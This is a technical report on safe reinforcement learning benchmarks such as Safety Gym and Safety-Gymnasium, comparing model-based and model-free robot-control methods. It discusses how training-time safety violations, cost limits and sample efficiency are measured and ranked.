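# Model-based and model-free safe reinforcement learning on Safety Gym: violations during training and sample efficiency

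## The question, the benchmarks and the two families of methods

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay under a limit. This is difficult because an agent often learns which actions are dangerous by taking them. Mistakes in a simulator do no real damage, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), expected training to shift towards the real world because some settings, especially those where AI systems interact with people, are hard to simulate well. Mistakes in the real world can break equipment or hurt someone.

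If an agent must learn by acting, how many unsafe events does it cause before it is competent? Does it cause fewer if it learns a model of its environment that predicts what its actions will lead to, and uses the predictions to avoid bad actions? Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, and its successor Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University published in 2023. Both record reward and unsafe events separately.

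### The constrained Markov decision process

Each task is a Markov decision process. The agent observes its situation and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new situation with probabilities that depend only on the current situation and the action. This exchange is called an environment step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in practice it is a neural network. An episode is a sequence of steps from a fresh start to a fixed end, and the return is the total reward in an episode.

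A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, which marks unsafe events. With rₜ for the reward at step t, cₜ for the cost, π for the policy and E for the average over many episodes, the problem is:

maximise R(π) = E[Σ rₜ] over all policies π, subject to C(π) = E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

A human chooses the cost limit, d. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but Ray and colleagues use a single cost, cₜ, which is 1 if anything unsafe happened at step t and 0 otherwise. The episodic cost is therefore the number of unsafe steps. They set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so up to 2.5% of an acceptable policy's steps may be unsafe.

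The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a policy that spends 100 steps in danger in one episode out of four, and none in the other three, meets a limit of 25 exactly. It also applies to the finished policy and not to its training, so an agent can commit many violations while learning and still end with an acceptable policy. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not by itself specify how to stay within the limit while learning, or how to score a learner that exceeded it. For scoring, they proposed the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the total number of environment steps taken.

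### Safety Gym

Each Safety Gym environment combines a robot, a task and a level of difficulty. The simplest robot, Point, moves in a plane, with one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independent wheels, which the agent must coordinate even to drive straight. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls on each leg, so the agent must learn to walk as well as navigate.

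In the Goal task the robot drives to a marked circle, whereupon a new circle appears somewhere else. In Button it must press whichever of several buttons is currently lit, and in Push it has to shove a box into the goal circle. Clutter makes this dangerous:

- Hazards are circles on the ground. The robot can drive straight through them, at a cost.
- Vases are small, light blocks, and the robot incurs a cost by touching or moving them.
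- Pillars are rigid and fixed in place.
- Gremlins move about, and the robot has to keep out of their way.

Pressing the wrong button also counts as unsafe in the Button task. These elements pose different prediction problems. The agent has to time its movements to avoid a moving gremlin. Hazards have no physical effect, so a model that predicted only the robot's motion would not account for them, and the agent has to learn the cost separately.

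Level 0 environments contain nothing unsafe and are for debugging. Level 1 environments have some unsafe elements, and level 2 environments have many. Three robots, three tasks and two constrained levels give 18 constrained environments. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car agents for 10 million steps each and Doggo agents for 100 million, so running all 18 environments takes 720 million steps for one algorithm with a single random seed. They recommend a subset, SG6, for researchers with less computing power. It consists of PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, which include each robot, task and constrained level at least once. SG6 needs 150 million steps on the same schedule.

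The simulator redraws the positions of all objects at the start of every episode, so an agent has to react to what it perceives and cannot succeed by memorising a route. It perceives objects mainly through "pseudo-lidar". Instead of measuring distance with light beams, as real lidar does, the program loops over the objects near the robot and writes their distances into a ring of bins around it, with a separate ring for each kind of object. If several objects of one kind lie in the same direction, the bin records only the nearest. According to the Safety Gym documentation copied at Ecosyste.ms, each bin also adds a weak signal to its neighbours, so the reading changes smoothly as an object passes from one bin to the next.

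### One episode of PointGoal1

PointGoal1 is the Goal task at level 1 with the Point robot. In the newer version, documented on Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the simulator scatters eight hazards, one vase, a goal and the robot over a square three units wide. The original source code, *engine.py*, checks that the episode starts at zero cost, so the robot never begins inside a hazard.

The agent receives 60 numbers. Twelve come from the robot's motion sensors and 48 from three lidar rings, one each for the goal, hazards and the vase. Each ring has 16 bins and a range of three units. The agent responds with two numbers between −1 and 1, for turning and driving. In the original code, each environment step then advances the physics simulation by ten small increments.

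The reward for each step is (D_last − D_now)·β, where D_last and D_now are the distances to the goal before and after the move and β is a scaling factor. Reaching the goal earns a bonus, and *engine.py* sets both β and the bonus to 1 by default. With β at 1, the step rewards on the way to a goal add up to the distance closed, whatever route the robot takes, so a detour around a hazard loses no reward directly. But detours take extra steps, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps however many goals the robot has reached, so a robot that takes them reaches fewer goals.

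Suppose the straight line to the goal crosses a hazard, and the robot needs twelve steps to get through. It incurs a cost of 12, but the hazard doesn't slow it down or end the episode. If it does this three times, its episodic cost is 36, over the limit of 25, and it may well have collected more reward than a more careful robot. Hitting the vase adds no cost at this level, though it would at level 2.

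### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym depends on mujoco-py, an interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator that has been unsupported since 2021, and OpenAI has archived the Safety Gym code. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the environments directly on MuJoCo. It kept the three robots and three tasks, and added two robots (Racecar and Ant) and more tasks. In Circle, the robot earns reward by following a circle without crossing a boundary. The Velocity tasks reward robots for running fast and assign a cost when they exceed a speed limit. Other tasks give the agent only camera images, involve several agents at once, or use simulated robotic hands. The software returns the cost at each step as a separate value, whereas Safety Gym put it in a dictionary of extra information.

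Ji, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car in Safety-Gymnasium to stop them oscillating excessively. PointGoal1 in Safety-Gymnasium is therefore not quite the same task as PointGoal1 in Safety Gym, which matters when comparing results across the two.

OmniSafe, from the same group, is a library of algorithm implementations and adds no new benchmark tasks. Researchers can run its algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium's environments with a few lines of code. Sources differ on which model-based methods it includes. The preprint, *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), lists seven: SafeLOOP, CCEPETS, RCEPETS, CAPPETS, LA-MBDA, SMBPO and MBPPO-Lag. The journal version (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) mentions model-based algorithms as a category but does not list any. The project's online documentation, OmniSafe's *Supported Algorithms*, lists only the first four. Anyone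 planning to rerun LA-MBDA, SMBPO or MBPPO-Lag should first check that the code exists.

Safety-Gymnasium also came with its own library, SafePO, which has 16 algorithms. The results tables in the Safety-Gymnasium paper include only model-free methods, so the benchmark's reference scores can't be used to compare model-based and model-free methods under the same conditions.

### How the two families learn

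A model-free method learns which actions turn out well and does more of them, without trying to predict the environment. On-policy methods learn only from data collected with the current policy. The best known are TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which both limit how far the policy can shift in one update. In the 2019 experiments, a Point or Car agent acted for 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, under a fixed policy. The algorithm then estimated which actions had led to more reward or cost than expected, adjusted the policy slightly, and discarded the batch. It largely has to discard the data because the estimates are valid only for the policy that produced it.

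Off-policy methods store each step in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so one collision can contribute to hundreds of updates. They learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given situation. Safe variants also learn a second function that estimates future cost. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a common off-policy method, and OmniSafe includes a constrained version of it.

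A model-based method uses its data to train a neural network that predicts the next observation, reward and cost from the current observation and a candidate action. The method can chain these predictions into an imagined future, which uses no environment steps and causes no real harm. The OmniSafe preprint groups its seven model-based methods by how they use these predictions. Some plan before each real action by trying many action sequences in the model, then carry out the start of the best one that looks safe. Others train a policy on imagined experience, much as a model-free method trains on real experience. A third group makes its cost predictions deliberately pessimistic, so the agent assumes something close to the worst where the model is unsure.

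The pessimism is needed because models are wrong, particularly early in training. A planner that searches thousands of predicted trajectories for the one with the highest reward tends to find model errors that make a trajectory look better than it is, such as a gap between two hazards that does not exist. A model also cannot predict a danger that resembles nothing in its data. Methods in both families probably cannot avoid every unsafe event when they learn from scratch, so the comparison is about how many occur.

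A model might reduce the number of unsafe steps during training by making each step safer or by shortening training. Shorter training can help a lot even if the agent behaves no more safely at any moment. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 throughout a run of 10 million steps would cause 250,000 unsafe steps. If it stayed at the same limit but finished training in 1 million steps, it would cause 25,000.

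### The Lagrangian method

Neither family has a built-in way to respect a cost limit. The most common addition is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting a penalty for cost, with an adjustable weight, from the reward. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* illustrates it with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed, the designer has to guess the right amount. A fine that is too small relative to the earnings leaves reckless driving profitable, and one that is too large may stop the car from learning anything. With the Lagrangian method, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

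Formally, let θ stand for the parameters of the policy and λ for the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + α · (gradient of R(θ) − λ·C(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C(θ) − d))

The step sizes α and η are small positive numbers. The first line improves the policy for the current λ. The second raises λ when the episodic cost is above the limit d, lowers it when the cost is below, and keeps it from going negative. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, an episodic cost of 60 raises λ by 0.35, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. At λ = 0.35, the twelve-step shortcut through a hazard in PointGoal1 incurs a penalty of 4.2, which is more than the reward for a typical goal, so going around becomes the better choice.

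The rule adjusts λ in response to violations that have already happened. Ji, Zhang and colleagues start λ at 0.001 in most of their single-agent Lagrangian methods, so violations carry almost no penalty at first, and λ rises only as the agent commits them. They note that a higher starting value makes early exploration safer but can keep the agent from learning the task. If the step size η is too large, λ overshoots, the agent becomes too cautious, λ collapses and the violations return.

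One popular variant reduces this oscillation with a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, which responds to the current excess, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a more general controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and includes the classic and PID rules as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to supply the multiplier and adds a term to the objective to stabilize the network's training.

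Both model-free and model-based methods can use the Lagrangian method. PPO-Lagrangian applies it to a policy that learns from real experience, while MBPPO-Lag, one of the seven model-based methods in the OmniSafe preprint, applies it to a policy that learns from a model's predictions.

### The 2019 conjecture

Ray and colleagues tested five on-policy algorithms: PPO, TRPO, a Lagrangian version of each, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. They argue that model-free methods without a replay buffer face a basic limit on how far they can reduce harm in training, because "they must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them."

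Once an on-policy agent has become fairly safe, its new batches contain few entries into hazards, and it has discarded the old batches. If its policy starts to drift back towards danger, it can get the data to correct this only from new violations. An agent that stores old data could learn again from past violations, and one with a model could also predict violations in layouts it has never encountered.

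This made model-based methods a natural candidate, but that was a conjecture the 2019 experiments did not test. Ray and colleagues named both model-based and "memory-based" methods as the promising directions, and an off-policy method such as SAC with a Lagrangian penalty has a memory but no model. If a model-based agent causes fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, the reason may be its model, or simply that it kept its data. Separating these explanations requires a model-free off-policy method in the same comparison.

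## Choosing what to measure

A run of 10 million steps contains 10,000 episodes, each with its own return and cost, and comparing runs requires summarizing these in a few numbers. Several common measures are misleading when runs differ greatly in length, as they often do between model-based and model-free agents. In some published comparisons, the model-based agent trains for about 10,000 steps and the model-free agents train for 10 million.

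### The basic measures

Suppose a run has K episodes of T steps each, so the agent takes N = K·T steps. Let Rₖ be the return and Cₖ the cost of episode k, and let d be the cost limit.

- Final return = the average of Rₖ over the last m episodes
- Final episodic cost = the average of Cₖ over the last m episodes
- Total training cost = the sum of Cₖ over all K episodes
- Cost rate = total training cost / N
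- Excess cost of episode k = max(0, Cₖ − d)
- Steps to feasibility = the smallest n such that the episodic cost stays at or below d from step n to the end of the run

Final return and final episodic cost describe the policy that training produced. The other four describe what happened on the way.

There is no standard value of m. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) averages the last 50 training episodes. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) uses the last 100 epochs, where an epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. A long window smooths out noise but mixes in older, worse policies. A model-based run that lasts only ten episodes can't fill a window of 50, so its final scores have to come from separate test episodes.

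### The case for the cost rate

Ray and colleagues call their choice of the cost rate "potentially controversial". They prefer it to total training cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, and to excess cost because it counts every unsafe step. In their view, equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk, so a collision should count even if the episode stayed within the limit. The cost rate also makes it easy to check whether the average training episode met the limit d, which it did if the cost rate times the episode length T is at most d. For d = 25 and T = 1,000, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

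They concede that a very long run can "average away" bad behaviour early in training. Suppose an agent takes 20,000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000, a cost rate of 0.2, and then settles at 10 unsafe steps per episode. By 10 million steps it has taken another 99,000 unsafe steps, but its cost rate has fallen to about 0.012, below 0.025.

This weakness is serious when comparing model-based and model-free methods. Suppose a model-free agent trains for 10 million steps at a cost rate of 0.025, and a model-based agent trains for 10,000 steps, 230 of them unsafe. The model-based figures are realistic. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports 231 unsafe steps in its agent's first 10,000 on PointGoal2. The two cost rates are nearly equal, at 0.025 and 0.023, but the model-free agent took 250,000 unsafe steps and the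 model-based agent 230, about a thousandth as many. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tomato-picking robot that damages tomatoes while it learns. Its owner would care how many tomatoes it ruined, which the cost rate alone would not show.

Ray and colleagues write that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. This is true when runs have the same number of training steps, as they did for all the algorithms tested on a given robot.

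Total training cost has the opposite flaw, because it favours stopping early. An agent that trains for one episode and learns nothing will have a very low total. The fair comparison is the total cost each agent accumulated during training before it reached the same level of competence, which has to be defined.

### Normalised scores and the ranking rule

Returns and costs vary a great deal between environments, so a plain average over environments would mostly reflect the ones with large numbers. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each agent's scores by those of unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost, in the same environment:

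normalised return = R / R_PPO

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C_PPO − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ_PPO

Here R, C and ρ are the agent's return, episodic cost and cost rate at the end of training, and ε, set to 10⁻⁶, prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO ends with a return of 20, an episodic cost of 65 and a cost rate of 0.06. An agent with a return of 10, an episodic cost of 35 and a cost rate of 0.03 would score 0.5 for return, 0.25 for episodic cost and 0.5 for cost rate. Ray and colleagues then average each score over environments and seeds.

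The normalised violation breaks down if unconstrained PPO is already within the limit. The denominator then shrinks to ε, and an agent that exceeds the limit by a single unsafe step scores a million. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found two tasks in *CRAX*, a newer benchmark in the style of Safety-Gymnasium, where unconstrained PPO stays within the limit at the easiest level. It is therefore worth checking PPO's cost before applying the formula to new tasks.

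Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the limit below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet the limit and trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. This rule leaves many pairs unranked, such as when one agent has both a higher return and a higher cost rate. It also can't rank a model-based agent trained for 10,000 steps against a model-free agent trained for 10 million, because it requires equal training.

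A sharp cut-off at the cost limit ranks methods lower even when they exceed it only slightly. In the CarGoal results of Belouadah and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian earned a slightly higher return than their own method (27.7 against 27.1), but it ranks lower because its cost was over the limit (26.8 against 24.0). The uncertainty on its cost was ±2.0, a range that included the limit. Ray and colleagues allow for this when they compare averages by accepting a violation "within noise of zero".

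### Oscillation and excess cost

Ray and colleagues also concede that the cost rate cannot distinguish a steady run from an unstable one. An agent with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same cost rate, 0.025, as an agent whose episodic cost alternates between 0 and 50. But only the alternating agent exceeds the limit of 25, and it does so by 25 in every other episode.

Theorists have run into the same problem. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to add up violations over training. In this report's notation, with C(πₖ) for the expected cost of the policy in episode k, they are:

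weak regret = Σ (C(πₖ) − d)

strong regret = Σ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the weak version, a very cautious episode contributes a negative number that cancels an unsafe one. The alternating agent's weak regret is therefore zero after any even number of episodes, although half its episodes are unsafe. Müller and colleagues note that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for crashing a vehicle into a wall. Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate in this way, and nearly all earlier guarantees for them covered only weak regret. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls the same two sums "cancel" and "hard", and notes that the hard sum is never smaller than the cancel sum.

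Tomilin and colleagues turn the strong version into a practical score, cumulative violation, and pair it with a score for speed of learning, reward efficiency:

reward efficiency = 1 / (R*·(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ R̂(t) dt

cumulative violation = 1 / (d·(T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(0, Ĉ(t) − d) dt

R̂(t) and Ĉ(t) are the agent's evaluated return and episodic cost after t steps, and both integrals run from the start of training, T₀, to the end, T₁. R* is the best final return on the task among the constrained methods compared.

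Reward efficiency is the area under the reward curve, scaled so that an agent earning R* throughout training would score 1. An agent that earns nothing for the first tenth of training and R* from then on scores 0.9. Because R* depends on which methods are compared, adding a strong method can lower the other methods' scores.

Cumulative violation is the average excess cost as a fraction of the limit. The alternating agent's excess is 0 in one episode and 25 in the next, an average of 12.5, so its cumulative violation is 12.5 / 25 = 0.5. The steady agent scores 0. In real runs on one task, all four methods that Tomilin and colleagues examined met the limit by the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier.

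Cumulative violation depends on how many episodes are averaged into each point of the cost curve. If each point averages two consecutive episodes, the alternating agent's curve is flat at 25 and its cumulative violation drops to 0. If each point is a single episode, a policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 will register violations whenever an episode goes above 25 by chance. Müller and colleagues avoid this problem by using each policy's expected cost, but experimenters can only estimate that cost from samples. Both sides of a comparison should therefore use the same number of episodes per point.

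Cumulative violation is also a poor substitute for total training cost, for two reasons. It is an average over the run, so, like the cost rate, it hides differences in run length. A score of 0.5 corresponds to 125,000 unsafe steps above the limit in a run of 10,000 episodes, but only 125 in a run of ten. It also ignores unsafe steps up to the limit, so an agent with 25 unsafe steps per episode and an agent with one per episode both score 0. That is correct if 25 unsafe steps per episode are acceptable, but the total matters more if each one does damage.

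### The agent that stands still

An agent can get a perfect score on every cost measure above by doing nothing. In PointGoal1 the robot starts outside all the hazards, and the hazards don't move, so a parked robot has an episodic cost of 0 for as long as it stays parked. Its steps to feasibility are also 0. (In the Button tasks a moving gremlin might still bump into it.)

The ranking rules do not solve this. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, the parked robot ranks above every agent that exceeds the limit, and no agent that incurs any cost can dominate it, because that would require an equal or lower cost rate. Liu and colleagues use a stricter rule, although they describe it as Safety Gym's. They rank the agent with the lower episodic cost higher and use return only to break ties. Under that rule, an agent could beat a parked robot only by earning a higher return without any unsafe steps. Their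 agents did move and reach goals, but this affected their ranking only when costs were equal.

Real training runs end near this extreme. Wagner and colleagues trained ten existing model-free methods with a cost limit of 0. In the Velocity task with Hopper, a one-legged robot, C-TRPO ended with almost no cost and a return of 4.2, while their own method reached a return of 860, also with almost no cost. On PointGoal2, CPO finished with an episodic cost of 9.3, well within the usual limit of 25, but its return of −1.5 was worse than that of a robot that never moved.

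Wagner and colleagues address this with two measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes with no unsafe steps. Safe reward is the average return after setting the return of every episode with an unsafe step to 0. A parked robot has a safety probability of 1 but a safe reward of 0, so the two measures together distinguish it from a robot that does the task safely. Safe reward is too strict for tasks with a cost limit of 25, because one unsafe step removes the whole episode's return. A natural adaptation is to set the return to 0 only when the episode's cost exceeds the limit d.

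Another approach is to divide violations by opportunities. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, counts violations per safety-critical situation. It also reports coverage, which is low when a robot stalls before it meets many such situations. *Recovery RL* (2020) compares methods by how efficiently they trade constraint violations for task successes. In Safety Gym, the equivalent would be unsafe steps per goal reached, which gives the parked robot no score because it reaches no goals.

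### Defining steps to feasibility

Papers have no standard measure of how quickly an agent becomes safe and competent. Liu and colleagues report the number of interactions "needed to converge" but do not define convergence. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) counts the samples a model-based agent needs to match model-free performance, and reports 10 to 20 times fewer. This measure is sensible, but the performance to be matched depends on which model-free agent is chosen for comparison.

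Some measures with similar names measure different things. Belouadah and colleagues define "time to safety" as the number of epochs between the start of a violation and the agent's return to the limit. An agent could recover quickly every time and still violate the limit throughout training. They also report violation frequency, the share of epochs over the limit, but count only epochs after the first 30% of training. This excludes the period when an agent learning from scratch is likely to be most dangerous. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the point in training by which 90% of all violations have occurred. An early point means that violations became rare later on, but it doesn't show how many there were.

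A usable definition adds a minimum return, R_min, to the cost condition:

steps to feasibility = the smallest n such that, at every checkpoint from step n to the end of the run, average cost ≤ d and average return ≥ R_min

The experimenter should fix R_min before training starts and use the same value for every method. A reasonable choice is half the best return that any published method has earned on the task within the limit. Half of PPO-Lagrangian's return would be simpler, but it would be too low on hard tasks. In Ray and colleagues' experiments with the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average normalised return was 0.0, so a robot that stayed still would come close to passing.

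The cost condition needs a small tolerance. A well-tuned Lagrangian agent keeps its cost close to the limit, because staying further below it can mean giving up reward. If its true average equals the limit of 25, its measured average will be above 25 at about half the checkpoints, and it may never qualify under the strict definition. A tolerance of 10%, or 2.5 unsafe steps, would let it qualify. Using the same tolerance for every method is more important than the exact figure.

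The step count has to include data that the agent collected before it began to learn. On PointGoal1, Liu and colleagues' model-based agents converged after 5,000 steps, but they had started with another 5,000 steps of random actions. Leaving those out would halve the count. The experimenter should also report any run that never qualifies, because averaging only the successful runs would make an unreliable method look fast.

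This definition makes total training cost much more informative. The total up to step n is the number of unsafe steps the agent took before it was both safe and useful, which is close to what the comparison is meant to measure. An agent that stops training before step n gains no advantage, because it has not qualified. For a model-free agent that qualifies after 4 million steps, the total excludes unsafe steps in another 6 million it did not need.

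### Unsafe steps that come in a row

A robot that sits in a hazard for 25 steps has the same episodic cost as one that clips the edge of 25 hazards for a single step each. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that the long stay is worse. They also argue that it is less useful for learning, since an agent finds out where the boundary of a dangerous area lies by visiting the boundary. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which takes five steps to calculate:

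1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken sequence of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Take the largest of these values in each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes the agent collects between updates.
4. Keep only the highest values across rollouts, such as the top tenth.
5. Average the values that remain.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, the robot that sits in the hazard scores 0.025 and the robot that clips the edges scores 0.001.

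The measure shows differences that the cost rate misses. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small navigation task that Eckel and colleagues designed, CPO and an off-policy method called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, though these are averages over only three seeds. Dividing by episode length also helps in tasks where an episode can end early, because a robot that falls over after 50 steps can't accumulate much cost, however recklessly it behaved.

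EMCC also has problems. In these experiments, the on-policy agents collected 10 or 20 episodes per rollout and the off-policy agents collected one. The largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value even if the agents behave identically, so step 3 favours the off-policy methods. CPO is on-policy and still scored lower than WCSAC, so this bias doesn't explain that result. An agent that has settled on an unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian had low values late in training because it took a short path straight through the forbidden area. Its final episodic cost was about 9, against a limit of 5. EMCC is therefore best used as a supplement to the episodic cost. Whether a long violation is worse than several short ones depends on the hazard, and Safety Gym's default costs don't record how severe a violation is.

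### Training costs and test costs

Experimenters can measure costs in the episodes an agent learns from or in separate test episodes, where they freeze the policy. Ray and colleagues recommend that any measure of safety during training count all of the agent's actual experience, not only its behaviour in tests. The two can differ considerably because many agents add randomness to their actions to explore during training and switch it off for tests. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations research problems, reports significant discrepancies between training and evaluation results. Tomilin and colleagues compute their cumulative violation from evaluated costs, so it may miss some of the violations that exploration causes.

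Test episodes are the right way to judge a finished policy. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them thoroughly. It trains each method with ten seeds, picks one saved version of the policy per seed using ten-episode evaluations, and tests each of these on 1,000 new episodes. The resulting 10,000 test episodes per method measure precisely how safe the chosen policies are, but not how many violations occurred in finding them. Choosing a saved version also hides instability, because a policy that was good only briefly before getting worse can still be chosen. Wagner and colleagues state that they consider only the safety of the finished policy and assume that training happens somewhere harmless.

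When a model-based training run is short, testing can take as many steps as training. Ten test episodes of 1,000 steps take 10,000 steps, the length of the entire training run in the first example. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it would double the time in which something could go wrong. A study should therefore report the steps and costs of its test episodes separately from training.

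| Question | Measure | Read it together with |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the finished policy do the task? | Final return | Final episodic cost |
| Is the finished policy safe enough? | Final episodic cost, from test episodes | Final return |
| How many unsafe steps did learning take? | Total training cost up to the point of feasibility | Number of runs that never qualified |
| How dangerous was the average training step? | Cost rate | Length of the run |
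| How far did training go over the limit? | Cumulative violation | Total training cost |
| How soon was the agent both safe and useful? | Steps to feasibility, with a minimum return | Number of runs that never qualified |
| How quickly did the agent learn the task? | Reward efficiency | Cumulative violation |
| Were the violations long or brief? | EMCC | Episodic cost |

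## Setting the cost limit

Cumulative violation, steps to feasibility and whether a finished policy counts as safe enough all depend on the cost limit, d. The usual value is 25, but Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym's environments to report costs and left the limit to whoever builds the system. In their own experiments, they used 25 for every constrained algorithm, robot and task without giving a reason.

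"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the cost limit should correspond to that point. The point might be fairly high for a robot that brushes against cardboard boxes, but it is probably close to zero for one that works beside people. Safety Gym's hazards do no physical damage, so the saturation point can't be worked out from the simulation. Using a limit of 25 makes papers easier to compare, but it doesn't establish how much danger is acceptable.

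### How strict a limit of 25 is

One way to judge a limit is to compare it with the cost of an agent that ignores safety. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) reports results for such an agent trained for 5 million steps on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its episodic cost was 34 on PointPush1, 52 on PointGoal1, 103 on PointButton1 and 179 on PointGoal2. A limit of 25 would require cutting that cost by about a quarter on PointPush1 and by 86% on PointGoal2.

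How strict a cost limit is also depends on episode length. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues apply the limit of 25 to episodes of 200 to 2,000 steps, which allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in the shortest episodes and 0.0125 in the longest.

Sometimes an agent meets the limit without being trained to. In CRAX's Humanoid Height task, a humanoid robot moves forward under a low ceiling, and in Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot steps between hazard zones. At the easiest level, unconstrained PPO ended with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, respectively. Every other method also met the limit, so safety scores on these tasks do not distinguish the methods. PPO also had the highest return of all eight methods on Humanoid Height, which counted as a win in the benchmark's tally of the best safe results.

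PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of only 2,793 on Humanoid Height, compared with PPO's 5,230. Its cost was 6.4, well below the limit of 25, so the limit did not require giving up this much reward. Part of the reason may be that CRAX adjusts the Lagrangian penalty by comparing the average cost per step with 25/1,000, or 0.025. A humanoid that falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 5 averages 0.05 per step, so the penalty rises even though the episode's cost is far below 25.

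Whether a limit binds also depends on the length of training. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained unconstrained PPO for 1 million steps on Safety-Gymnasium's humanoid velocity task. The trained policy had a cost of 1.3 and a return of 506, probably because the robot had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit. The best published return they cite for 10 million steps is 6,621. Comparisons with model-based methods often use short runs, so it is worth checking that the limit binds at the run length used.

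### How the ranking changes with the limit

The limit is both a target that the algorithm trains towards and a pass mark for the finished policy. Changing only the pass mark can reorder the methods. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on the easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task, with a target of 25 for the constrained ones. The winner depends on where the pass mark lies:

| Pass mark | Best method that passes | Return | Episodic cost |
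|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | PPO with a fixed penalty for cost | 27.1 | 10.2 |
| 25 | PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| 26 | FOCOPS, another on-policy constrained method | 37.2 | 25.1 |

The first row is an unfair comparison for PPO-Lagrangian, which was trained with a limit of 25 rather than 15. A proper test requires retraining each method at each limit.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested two model-free methods, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, on PointGoal2 with different cost limits. Each run lasted 10 million steps. Returns fell sharply when the cost limit was low, and neither method came close to the model-based agents' returns at the same level of violations.

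Latyshev and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 2 and 25 on seven tasks, for 5 million steps each:

| Task | Return, limit 2 | Return, limit 25 | Final cost, limit 2 | Final cost, limit 25 | Cost rate, limit 2 | Cost rate, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 0.040 | 0.057 |
| PointPush1 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 33.5 | 24.2 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
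| PointButton1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 43.7 | 33.6 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| CarGoal1 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 30.5 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.8 | 0.025 | 0.038 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0 | 23.6 | 0.022 | 0.064 |

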